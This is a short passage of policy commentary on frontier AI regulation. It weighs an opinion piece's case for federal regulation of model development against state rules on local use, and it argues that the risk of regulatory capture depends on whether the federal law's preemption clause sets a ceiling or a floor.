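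The case for regulation by Congress depends more on the nature of the technology than on Congress's resistance to lobbyists. In the opinion piece *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, lockestep1776 argues that a developer trains a frontier model once, in one place, and then supplies it everywhere, so states should regulate its local use and leave its development to Congress. A federal regulator could also pay for expertise that no state can match. But how much the industry would gain by capturing that regulator depends on the preemption clause. If the clause barred states from setting stricter rules, companies that weakened the federal rules would weaken protections in every state. If it set only a federal minimum, they would still have to persuade California, New York and Illinois not to go further.
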